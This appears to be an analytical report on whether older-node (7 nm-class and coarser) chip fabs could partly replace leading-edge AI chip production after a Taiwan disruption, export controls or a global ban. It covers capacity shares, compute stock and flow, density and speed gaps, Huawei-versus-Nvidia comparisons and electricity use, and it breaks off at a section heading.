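# Mature-Node Chip Production as a Partial Substitute After a Leading-Edge Cutoff

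## What would a leading-edge cutoff stop, and what would be left?

Chipmakers sort their factories by generation. The few factories of the newest generation, called the leading edge, make nearly all the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most of these factories are in Taiwan and belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A leading-edge cutoff is any event that takes this supply away, such as a blockade or earthquake that stops Taiwan's factories, or an export ban on a single country. Older-generation factories operate in many more places and can also make AI chips, but each chip does less work and uses more electricity doing it. Mature-node production here means using those factories after a cutoff to keep adding to AI compute, the total computing power available for AI.

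### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a silicon disc usually 12 inches across. A factory, or fab, deposits, prints and etches layer after layer on the wafer until it holds billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. The printing equipment limits a single die to about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, so designers who want more silicon put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell processor connects two large logic dies, which do the calculations, to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory dies piled on top of one another to supply data to the logic dies quickly. The logic dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and together they form a package. The industry calls this assembly step advanced packaging,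 and TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Each server holds several packages, and one Nvidia rack links 72 packages at high speed.

A process node is one generation of the technology that prints transistors. Its label, such as 7 nm or 3 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), once tracked the size of real features. *The chip landscape*, the OECD's December 2025 survey of the world's fabs, dates the end of that link to the 14/16 nm generation. Below that, the names reflect changes in transistor design and marketing decisions. Transistor density is a better guide. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia's new Rubin processor depends on, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has in mass production fits 113 million, by Epoch AI's figures.

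Much of that difference comes from lithography, the printing of circuits with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength too long to draw the finest lines in one pass, so a fab draws them in several, each slightly offset from the last. This is called multipatterning, and every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes, draw the same lines in one pass. The OECD treats EUV as required for nodes of 5 nm and below. SMIC's densest process, N+3, comes close to that threshold using DUV alone. Epoch AI describes it as 7 nm in one place and as 5–7 nm-class in another.

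Defects fall at random across a wafer, so the share of dies that work, called the yield, shrinks exponentially as die area grows. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield would be about 26% for a 665 mm² die and about 45% for a 400 mm² die. These are roughly the sizes of the logic dies in two successive AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller die to improve yield as its production shifted towards SMIC.

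A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers it can process in a month. The OECD stresses that this measure is independent of die size, yield and type of chip, so two fabs with equal capacity can deliver very different amounts of compute. The OECD counts in 8-inch wafers, so dividing its totals by 2.25 gives the equivalent number of 12-inch wafers, the size modern fabs use.

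Analysts add up unlike chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), a chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e, and Huawei 1.5 million, worth 0.88 million. The average Nvidia chip thus counts for about 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip for about 0.6. The unit leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, and in those areas Huawei's hardware probably falls further behind than the ratio suggests.

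### Where "mature" begins

The chip industry classes 7 nm production as advanced and uses "mature" for much older processes. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) defines "legacy" chips as 28 nm and above, advanced logic as below 10 nm and, following the US Commerce Department, the leading edge as 5 nm or smaller. The market researcher TrendForce, as reported in TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023), classes 28 nm and above as mature and 16 nm and below as advanced.

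For AI chips after a cutoff, the more useful dividing line between leading-edge and older nodes is just below 7 nm-class. Leading edge here means 5 nm-class and finer, made with EUV. Older node means 7 nm-class and everything before it, including the denser variants that SMIC makes without EUV. The line falls there because export controls keep China from getting EUV machines, and 7 nm-class is about as far as a fab has got in volume without them. AI chips have also been made at 7 nm before, including Nvidia's A100, its main data-centre processor of 2020. A 28 nm plant could make an AI processor too, but 28 nm is several generations older, and the losses add up with each generation.

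### Three cases

Cutoffs differ in what they leave standing, and three cases mark out the range.

In **case A**, Taiwan's output stops, while Samsung in South Korea, Intel, and TSMC's plants abroad keep producing. The usual scenario is a war over the island, but a blockade or a large earthquake could also stop production. TSMC's first plant in Arizona is already producing, as Semafor reported in December 2025, and the company plans to open a second sooner than expected. How long the loss would last is very uncertain. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor output would fall to the levels of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These estimates measure different things, and the post calls the discussion mostly speculation.

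In **case B**, governments deny supply to one country while other countries keep their access. China has been in this position since 2022, when the United States restricted its access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Case B is the only case with a track record, but some of China's apparent output under the controls drew on foreign parts and stockpiles. A teardown of the Ascend 910C that Epoch AI cites found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

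In **case C**, all production finer than 7 nm-class stops everywhere. A worldwide ban on leading-edge chips would cause this, and a long failure in the supply and upkeep of EUV machines might, but no likely accident would. The case is useful mainly as a limit, because it shows what older nodes can do without help from newer ones.

Case A is worse for older nodes than case C, even though case C sounds the harshest. Case A stops Taiwan's 7 nm lines along with its 3 nm ones, while some leading-edge production continues elsewhere. Case C leaves every 7 nm line in the world running, including Taiwan's.

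That surviving production would start with little spare capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift*, found all three kinds of TSMC capacity still short in the third quarter of 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. They also found every main family of AI processors moving to that node in 2026. Making more wafers would require more cleanroom space, which takes years to build. Some capacity could be reassigned from phone chips to AI chips, but this is already happening. Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of 3 nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave few phone wafers to reassign by then.

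### How much of the capacity stands in Taiwan

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group, estimates that Taiwan had 69% of capacity below 10 nm in 2022. It forecasts that Taiwan's share will fall to 47% by 2032 while the United States' share rises from nothing to 28%. The familiar claim that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips is out of date. One source of it is a 2021 report by the association, which put 92% of capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and the other 8% in South Korea. Few fabs opened between the two counts, so most of the drop from 92% to 69% probably reflects a change in how capacity was counted.

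People also quote TSMC's company-wide figures as if they were figures for Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives the firm's share of the pure-play foundry market, meaning sales by companies that only make chips to other firms' designs. That share includes chips TSMC makes in Arizona and Japan, and it covers both old and new nodes.

TrendForce does estimate capacity by location. In a December 2023 release carried by Business Wire, it estimated that Taiwan had 68% of world capacity at 16/14 nm and finer, and nearly 80% for EUV-generation processes, a category in which it included 7 nm. TrendForce (2025) put Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at 71% in 2021 and forecast 58% for 2030.

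The newest count, the OECD's as of September 2025, gives Taiwan 1.55 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month of logic finer than 20 nm, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. Notes on the paper by Kotasthane (2025), in *The Chip Landscape*, appear to put South Korea at 0.39 million too. If so, Taiwan has 49% of the four-country total and a little less of the world total. This is the lowest available estimate of Taiwan's share, and it comes from the coarsest measure, which counts a 16 nm wafer the same as a 3 nm one. A good deal of the American figure is also Intel's capacity, much of which makes Intel's own processors. Intel's main recent process was labelled 10 nm for years, although its density is comparable to that of other firms' 7 nm processes. This helps explain why one count gives the United States no advanced logic in 2022 and another gives it a quarter of the four-country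 total in 2025.

| What the figure counts | Date | Taiwan's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Capacity at 16/14 nm and finer | 2023 | 68% | Business Wire |
| "EUV generation", including 7 nm | 2023 | nearly 80% | Business Wire |
| Logic below 20 nm, four largest producers | September 2025 | 49% (calculated) | OECD, Kotasthane |
| Advanced nodes | 2030 (forecast) | 58% | TrendForce |

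For 7 nm and finer combined, a share of 70 to 80% was a fair figure in 2022 and 2023, though it has probably slipped since as Arizona came into production. There is no trustworthy share for 7 nm-class alone because, according to the OECD, fabs often run several nodes and the available data do not consistently split a fab's capacity among them. TSMC's Fab 15B in Taichung remains the company's key 7 nm site, according to *Крупнейший в мире производитель TSMC сократил выпуск 28-нм чипов на четверть* (CNews, 2026), a Russian article that drew on Taiwanese press reports. Case A would therefore remove most of the world's 3 nm production and, on the same day, a large part of the 7 nm production that could substitute for it.

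Newer capacity is also replacing older capacity in Taiwan. At the neighbouring Fab 15A, output of mostly 28 nm wafers fell from about 200,000 to 150,000 a month in the first half of 2026. CNews reports that TSMC will re-equip the building for 4 nm production.

Not every fab that works at these dimensions can help replace leading-edge production, either. The OECD notes that most of the world's capacity between 6 and 22 nm makes memory chips, which is why almost 80% of South Korea's wafers fall into or near that band. Fabs for standard memory rarely make anything else. Of the 48 fabs in the data that can make logic below 20 nm, 96% make only that. The total number of "older-node wafers" therefore overstates how many AI chip designers could use.

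### Stock, flow, level and growth

Chips already in data centres keep running after a cutoff. They make up the compute stock, which is all the AI compute installed at a given time. A cutoff reduces the compute flow, which is the AI compute that producers add in a year. Next year's stock equals this year's stock plus the year's flow, minus whatever wears out or is no longer worth its electricity.

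Suppose the stock is 100 units, nothing wears out, and factories were about to add another 100. If a cutoff removes three quarters of that production, factories still add 25, so the stock rises to 125 instead of 200. The old chips may even gain value. Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's family) were still climbing in March 2026, when the chips were almost two generations old, because new chips were so hard to get.

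The cutoff's effect in later years depends on the kind of damage it does. A level effect lowers compute by a lasting factor without changing its growth rate, while a growth effect lowers the rate, so the gap keeps widening. The table shows a flow that would otherwise double every year. In one column, the cutoff permanently divides the flow by four. In the other, it has no effect in the first year but slows growth from 100% to 50% a year.

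| Year | Flow without a cutoff | Level effect: a quarter of the flow | Growth effect: 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 225 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 800 | 759 |
| 11 | 102,400 | 25,600 | 5,767 |

The level effect is a constant two-year delay, because two doublings make up a factor of four. The growth effect is smaller at first but exceeds the level effect in year 6, and by year 11 the flow is almost 18 times smaller than it would have been.

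A one-time drop in the flow is easy to confuse with slower growth in the flow when one looks only at the stock. If the quartered flow adds 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 units in successive years to the same 100 installed units, the stock grows by 25%, 40%, 57%, 73% and 84%, and only slowly returns to doubling. Someone measuring the stock two or three years after the cutoff would see a sharp slowdown, although the flow had doubled every year since the initial drop.

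## How much compute is lost when a chip is made on an older node?

An older-node chip holds fewer transistors per square millimetre, and each switches more slowly. A 7 nm-class chip has about half as many transistors as a 3 nm-class chip of the same area. With equally fast memory, it probably runs typical AI work about half as fast, though reasonable assumptions give a slowdown of anywhere from 1.5 to more than 3 times. The gap between the chips Nvidia and Huawei sell is much larger, because those chips differ in far more than their process.

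### Transistor density

TSMC's N3P process fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice the density of SMIC's N+3. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, imaged its transistors in cross-section and calculated a density of 113.4 million per square millimetre, which supports Epoch AI's figure for N+3. Their formula averages the densities of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (40%). The result describes tightly packed logic, and a finished chip is less dense on average because it also needs caches, long wires and external connections.

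Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 slightly ahead of TSMC's N6, a late 7 nm-class process with 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre, but it remains well short of 5 nm. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025), a second laboratory's teardown of the same chip, describes N+3 as "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million, which they consider level with TSMC's N5. By these figures, N5 is about 1.2 times as dense as N+3, and N3P is about 1.6 times as dense as N5.

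The gap is wider for a less refined 7 nm process. N+3 has cells 9.5% shorter and gates 9.5% closer together than SMIC's previous version, N+2. These two changes alone would make N+3 about 22% denser, so N3P would be about 2.4 times as dense as N+2. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) gives similar numbers from inside Nvidia's research group: about 1.7 times from 7 nm to 5 nm and less than 1.5 times from 5 nm to 3 nm, or at most 2.6 times for both steps.

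These factors apply to logic. Caches, the small memories on the logic die, have almost stopped shrinking on TSMC's latest nodes, according to Ahmad and Wagner. If cache fills a quarter of an older-node die and does not shrink while the logic halves in size, the die shrinks from 100 units of area to 62.5, a gain of 1.6 times instead of 2. AI chips carry a lot of cache, so they lose less on an older node than the logic factors suggest.

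Two processes with equal density can still produce chips of different speeds. Current flows through a modern transistor along thin ridges of silicon called fins, and a transistor with more fins can carry more current and switch faster. TSMC offers N6 customers a compact cell with two fins per transistor and a faster one with three, but Ahmad and Wagner found only a two-fin cell in the Kirin 9030. SMIC reaches its density partly by giving up current, so a chip on N+3 may run slower than its transistor count suggests. The Kirin performs about as well as leading Android phones from three years earlier, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to both the process and Huawei's core designs.

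### From transistors to speed

Twice the transistors rarely means twice the speed, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, models this for AI chips of about 800 mm². The model sorts the operations in an AI program into three kinds. Compute-bound operations keep the arithmetic units busy. Bandwidth-bound operations wait for large amounts of data from memory. Latency-bound operations do neither, and consist mostly of small, irregular steps. The speedup from moving to a newer node is then

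speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Here r_bw, r_c and r_l are the shares of running time that the older chip spends on bandwidth-bound, compute-bound and latency-bound work, and s_bw, s_c and s_l are the factors by which the newer chip speeds up each kind. The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took.

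For the move from 12 nm to 3 nm the study fills in the factors as follows.

- **Bandwidth, s_bw = 1.** The memory sits in separate stacks, so a denser logic die does not make it faster.
- **Compute, s_c = 14.5.** About 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit in the same area, and each runs about 2.2 times as fast.
- **Latency, s_l = 2.6.** Extra area for caches helps, but with diminishing returns. The study tries several exponents, and 2.6 is the square root of 6.7.

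It treats r_c = 0.64 and r_l = 0.1 as typical of large language models, which leaves r_bw = 0.26. The job that took 1 unit of time on the 12 nm chip now takes 0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039 = 0.343, a speedup of 2.9. The share of time spent waiting for memory rises from about a quarter to about three quarters. Even infinitely fast arithmetic and caches would give a speedup of only 3.8.

This makes the result insensitive to the compute factor. The value of 14.5 is generous because it assumes that the chip can run all its extra transistors at the higher clock speed, and Sankaralingam points out that modern chips cannot power all their transistors at once. Without the clock gain, s_c falls from 14.5 to 6.7, but the speedup falls only from 2.9 to 2.5.

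The step that matters most for a cutoff is 7 nm to 3 nm, for which *Defying Moore* reports a speedup of only 1.45. This figure is weaker than it looks because it holds for work that is already short of memory bandwidth on a 7 nm chip. The study divides the 12-to-3 nm speedup (2.9) by the 12-to-7 nm speedup (2.0), so the result is based on how the job's time was divided on the 12 nm chip. By the model's arithmetic, the same job would spend only 37% of its time on compute at 7 nm and half its time waiting for memory.

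Measurements in the same study raise the formula's result from 1.45 to 2.6. On Nvidia's A100, a real 7 nm chip, training the language model BERT spent 73% of its time on compute-bound operations, 17% on bandwidth-bound ones and 9% on latency-bound ones. The 64% is also the wrong kind of input, because the formula expects shares of time on the older chip and the study computed this one for a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100. Taken literally, the 64% means that moving the job back to 7 nm would make the compute-bound part take 4.7 times as long and the whole job 3.4 times as long.

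| Assumption about the work | Compute factor, 7 nm to 3 nm | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm time shares carried forward (the study's figure) | 4.7 | 1.45 |
| 64% compute-bound on the 7 nm chip | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| BERT shares measured on the A100 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 64% compute-bound on the 3 nm chip | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| BERT shares on the A100, N+3 against N3P, density only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| BERT shares on the A100, N+3 against N3P, density and clock speed | 3.2 | 2.2 |

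All rows keep memory bandwidth fixed, and all but the first are calculated here from the study's formula. The last two rows use the measured density gap between SMIC's and TSMC's processes instead of the study's density gain of 2.9, so they are the best guide to how much compute a Chinese fab loses. The study's factors for 5 nm and 3 nm are probably forecasts, because the cited sources for its scaling table are a 2017 paper whose equations stop at 7 nm and a 2019 news article on transistor costs.

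### How well the model matches real chips

The study tested its formula on two Nvidia chips, the 12 nm V100 and the 7 nm A100, using programs from MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks. It measured how each program's time on the V100 divided among the three kinds of work, then predicted the speedup on the A100 using the ratios of the two chips' peak compute and peak memory bandwidth as the speedup factors. For BERT, a language model, the predicted speedup was 2.3 times and the measured speedup was 2.1. For speech recognition, the prediction was 2.4 and the measurement was 2.2. Both figures were 2.1 for medical image segmentation. For each of two image-recognition programs, the measured speedup was 0.3 lower than predicted.

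The model's one large error was for a recommendation system, where it predicted a speedup of 1.8 and the measured speedup was 1.2. That program spent 65% of its time on the V100 on latency-bound operations, which the model predicts least accurately. In separate tests of single operations, the latency-bound ones sped up by factors of 1.2 to 1.4, while the model predicted 1.6. Language models have few such operations, so this error matters little here.

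The check supports the way the formula combines the three kinds of work. It does not test the two inputs behind the 2.9 figure, the node's compute factor and the assumption of fixed memory bandwidth, because it used the real chips' values for both. The scaling table allows 3.4 times the compute when moving from 12 nm to 7 nm, but Nvidia's chips gained about 2.6 times. Memory bandwidth, assumed to stay the same, rose about 1.7-fold.

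### Does memory bandwidth depend on the node?

The older node loses much more than the model suggests if memory gets faster along with the logic, but there are good reasons to treat the two separately. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory on their own processes, and *Defying Moore* points out that designers have built the circuits that connect a logic die to HBM even at 16 nm. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, made on SMIC's N+3, has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which Epoch AI considers comparable to the H100, even though the H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process.

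Data enters a logic die at its edges, so bandwidth grows with the die's perimeter while compute grows with its area. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter. Shrinking the transistors adds compute without adding room at the edge for memory connections. Spreading the same compute over more or larger older-node dies provides more total edge, so a designer could attach more memory per unit of compute.

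Memory has historically improved more slowly than compute in Nvidia's data-centre chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that peak FP16 compute (arithmetic on 16-bit numbers) doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. In the latest generation, however, bandwidth rises slightly more than peak compute. By Epoch AI's figures, it increases by a factor of 2.75, from 8 TB/s on Blackwell to 22 TB/s on Rubin.

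BERT's time shares show the effect of growing memory bandwidth. On the V100, BERT spent 72% of its time on compute. With fixed memory and the model's node factors, that share should have fallen to about 44% on a 7 nm chip, but it was 73% on the A100. Nvidia had added less compute than the node allowed and more bandwidth, which kept the arithmetic units busy. Leading-edge designers balance compute and bandwidth this way, so their customers get both gains together. Whether an older-node producer can match the bandwidth gain depends on who will sell it HBM, and that depends more on memory supply and export rules than on the producer's logic process.

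The next table shows how the loss grows as more of the work becomes compute-bound. For simplicity, it counts all the remaining time as waiting for memory.

| Share of time on compute, 7 nm chip | Density gap only (2.0), same memory | Density and clock (4.7), same memory | Density and clock (4.7), memory twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 64% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
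| 90% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Running a language model involves both kinds of work. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, which is compute-bound. It then produces the answer piece by piece, a phase called decode, which is bandwidth-bound because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every piece. An older-node chip with good HBM therefore loses little performance in decode, but in prefill it is slowed by the full compute gap between the nodes, as in the bottom row of the table.

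Huawei's current Ascend 950PR and 950DT chips share a compute die, but the 950PR has slower memory and is used for prefill. Huawei has too little HBM to do otherwise, so it uses many of its older-node dies for prefill, even though an older node slows that work the most.

### Can better design make up for the node?

The second half of *Defying Moore* argues that design can make up for the missing transistors. It describes Galileo, a 12 nm chip with a grid of simple cores that send each other data before it is requested. A conventional graphics processor keeps moving values in and out of main memory and needs large batches of work to fill its arithmetic units. Galileo reuses data already on the chip, so its units should sit idle less often. Galileo has been simulated but not built.

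| | G7 (12 nm, simulated) | A100 (7 nm) | G5 (12 nm, simulated) | H100 (5 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area, mm² | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak FP16 rate, trillion operations a second | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Clock speed, GHz | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Memory, GB | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Average speed against the Nvidia chip, inference / training | 2.5 / 2.2 | 1 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 1 |

The G7 version has almost the same peak rate as the A100, so its whole advantage comes from keeping its arithmetic units busy. The direction of that advantage is plausible, because GPUs leave much of their peak rate unused and the A100 uses area for 64-bit arithmetic that AI does not need.

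G5, the larger version, shows the limits of the approach. Matching the H100's peak compute at 12 nm would have required a die larger than 830 mm², the study's figure for the largest die a lithography machine can print, so the designers stopped at 590 trillion operations a second against the H100's 756. G5 still outperforms the H100 on average, but by only 10% in training, and it is slower on BERT training, the benchmark closest to training a large language model. The H100 is faster there because it automatically converts much of the work to FP8, an 8-bit number format, which made it 6.7 times as fast as the A100. As the study points out, G5 could use the same technique, which does not depend on transistor size, but the published comparison does not include it.

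There are other reasons to doubt the study's comparison. It compares simulated chips with measured ones, and only on a single machine, so it leaves out the overhead of splitting work across many chips. Both Galileo versions run at 2.4 GHz, 1.7 times the clock speed of Nvidia's chips, even though their process has slower transistors. G7's 16 GB of memory would hold about 8 billion model weights at 16 bits each, far too few for a large model. The study also uses a slow version of the H100. Epoch AI's figure for the H100 is 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, a third more than the study's.

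The larger problem is that leading-edge designers can use better architectures too. A specialised chip at 12 nm can beat a general one at 7 nm, but a specialised chip at 3 nm would beat both. After a cutoff, better architecture could raise the output of older nodes above estimates based on today's chips, but it would close the gap with the leading edge only if leading-edge designers failed to find the same improvements. They have missed some in the past. Sankaralingam criticises the whole industry, including his own employer, for shipping identical chips for prefill and decode when separate designs could have raised throughput 1.8 to 2.5 times. He also expects automated design tools to find many more such gains, though Nvidia would have those tools too.

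Design gains may not continue on a fixed node. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020), a survey, describes work by Fuchs and Wentzlaff on an "accelerator wall". Much of the benefit of specialised chips comes from finding good uses for a growing supply of transistors, so each new design gains less once that supply stops growing. A country stuck at 7 nm would reach this limit before its competitors. Better design can therefore reduce the initial loss, but it is a doubtful source of sustained growth.

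### Why the gap between products is larger than the gap between nodes

Nvidia's B300, the main Blackwell chip of 2026, has a peak rate of 13.5 PFLOPS (thousand trillion operations a second) in FP4, a 4-bit format. That is 6.75 times the 2 PFLOPS of Huawei's Ascend 950. Most of this gap has causes other than the older node. Epoch AI lists die area, transistor density, the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed, power and internal data paths as causes. The effects of die area and density are easy to separate from the rest.

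| Source of the gap | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die area | 2.1 | Two dies of about 850 mm² against two of about 400 mm² |
| Transistor density | 1.2 | TSMC 5 nm-class against SMIC N+3 |
| Arithmetic design, clock speed, power and data paths | 2.6 | What remains of 6.75 |

The density factor is small because the B300 uses a 5 nm-class process, TSMC's 4NP, rather than a 3 nm one. The table approximates 4NP's density with the estimate for N5.

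The H100's logic area (840 mm²) is close to the Ascend 950's total of about 800 mm², so comparing the two chips helps to break down the remaining factor of 2.6. In FP8 the H100 reaches about 2 PFLOPS and the Ascend 950 about 1. Allowing for the small differences in area and density leaves a factor of about 1.5. The node could explain nearly all of this, since the scaling table in *Defying Moore* lists 5 nm transistors as about 1.45 times as fast as 7 nm ones. The B300 and the H100 come from closely related processes, so the rise from 1.5 to 2.6 must come mostly from the B300's design and power budget, including how much of its silicon Nvidia devotes to FP4.

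Number formats also distort comparisons between chip generations. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the peak rate of the same silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that popular estimates of Nvidia's progress, which compare older chips in FP16 with newer ones in FP4, are nearly double their own. Older-node chips can use short formats as easily as new ones, and the Ascend 950 gets the same doubling. But some calculations need more than 4 bits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that formats can keep shrinking.

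Die area is harder to classify. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, which would make part of the area gap an indirect effect of the older node. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 also uses some of its die area for hardware that lets it run code written in the style of Nvidia's software.

The performance gap between chips also grows faster than the gap between the processes used to make them. Rubin, which Nvidia makes on N3P, has a peak FP4 rate of about 35 PFLOPS, 17.5 times that of the Ascend 950, although its transistors are only twice as dense. Rubin's rate is 2.6 times that of the B300, and higher density accounts for a factor of about 1.6. Some of the remaining gain comes from moving the input and output circuits onto separate dies, which frees space for arithmetic.

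The Huawei comparison is therefore too pessimistic for a cutoff that hits Nvidia itself, as in cases A and C. Nvidia would keep its designs and lose only the process. A version of Rubin with the same area on an N+3-class process would have about 18 PFLOPS if it lost density alone, and about 11 if its clock speed also fell as far as the scaling table implies. Either would be more than five times as fast as the Ascend 950. Nvidia would first have to redesign the chip for the older process, and *Defying Moore* puts a typical chip project at about 18 months. The redesigned chip would also use more electricity per operation, so it might reach its power limit well before its peak rate.

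## How much more electricity does older-node compute use?

Moving a chip design from a 3 nm-class process to a 7 nm-class one would probably raise its electricity use per operation by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The AI systems Huawei was selling in 2025 used about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's, a larger gap because the designs differed too. Even the larger gap has a limited effect, because AI chips cost several times as much as the electricity they use and a cutoff would make chips scarcer than power.

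### Why smaller transistors use less energy

A circuit computes by charging and draining its transistors and the wires between them. Each cycle of charging and draining uses roughly

E = C × V²

C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the transistor and its wire hold at a given voltage, and V is the supply voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance. Lowering the voltage saves even more energy because V is squared in the formula.

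For decades chipmakers reduced transistor dimensions and voltage together, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Each generation reduced both by a factor of about 1.4, which cut the energy per switch by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area and each switched 1.4 times as fast, yet the chip gave off no more heat per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner date the end of this pattern to the mid-2000s. Designers could not keep lowering the voltage because at very low voltages a transistor does not turn off completely and leaks current. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, and doubling the number of transistors at the same clock speed raises the heat by about 40%.

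*Defying Moore* estimates that a logic circuit using 1.00 unit of power at 12 nm would, at the same clock speed, use 0.61 at 7 nm and 0.43 at both 5 nm and 3 nm. These figures exclude memory and the links between chips. The study assumes 6 W for each stack of HBM with its controller, so about 30 W of the A100's 250 W would stay the same on any logic process.

By these figures, a 7 nm circuit uses 1.4 times as much power as a 5 nm or 3 nm one. The study shows no gain from 5 nm to 3 nm, which is doubtful because its 3 nm figures are probably forecasts. If 3 nm saved as much over 5 nm as 5 nm saved over 7 nm, a 7 nm circuit would use 2.0 times as much power as a 3 nm one.

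Clock speed can affect electricity use as much as the process node does. Nvidia sells the H100 as a 350 W card with a peak of 756 trillion 16-bit operations a second and as a 700 W module with a peak of 989 trillion. The module has more arithmetic units switched on and runs them faster, but it uses twice the power for only 31% more compute. The card does about 1.5 times as much work per watt, a bigger difference than *Defying Moore* finds between 7 nm and 5 nm. An older-node producer could save a lot of electricity by running its chips slowly, but it would then need more of them. After a cutoff, the owners of scarce chips would have reason to run them fast and accept the higher electricity bill.

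### What the process contributed and what design contributed

Peak operations per watt are easy to compare across Nvidia's cards. One trillion operations a second per watt equals one operation per picojoule (a trillionth of a joule).

| Chip, card version | Process | Peak 16-bit rate, trillion a second | Power limit, W | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | about 120 | 250 | 0.5 |
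| A100 | 7 nm | 312 | 250 | 1.25 |
| H100 | 5 nm-class | 756 | 350 | 2.16 |

The A100 and H100 figures come from *Defying Moore*. The V100's rate follows from the study's finding that the A100's peak is about 2.6 times the V100's, and Nvidia rates the V100 and A100 at 250 W each.

Work per watt rose by a factor of 2.6 from the V100 to the A100. The process contributed a factor of 1.6 (1.00 divided by 0.61), and design contributed another 1.6. From the A100 to the H100, work per watt rose by a factor of 1.7, with 1.4 from the process and 1.2 from design. The second split is more reliable because the study lists both chips at the same clock speed, 1.4 GHz, and its power figures hold only when clock speeds are equal.

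The gain from the A100 to the H100 is similar on real programs. *Defying Moore* calculates an average of 2.8 picojoules per operation for the A100 across its benchmarks and 1.9 for the H100. This 1.5-fold improvement is hardly more than the manufacturing process alone should give. Both chips use far more energy per operation in practice than at peak performance, because they draw power while their arithmetic units wait for data.

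The study's 12 nm design, Galileo, is meant to reduce that waste. In simulation, the version meant to compete with the A100 does seven times as much inference work per watt as that chip, and the larger version does 3.8 times as much as the H100. If those results held in manufactured chips, better design could more than offset the extra electricity an older node uses.

The simulated advantage is probably too large, however. The smaller Galileo has a power limit of 200 W and a peak of 324 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.62 picojoules per operation. The study reports an average of 0.38 picojoules, which is possible only if the chip runs well under its power limit or does much of its work in an 8-bit format, which uses less energy. Measured by peak rate and power limit, as in the table above, the smaller Galileo reaches 1.6 trillion operations a second per watt, 1.3 times the A100's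 figure and three quarters of the H100's.

### How efficient is SMIC's best process?

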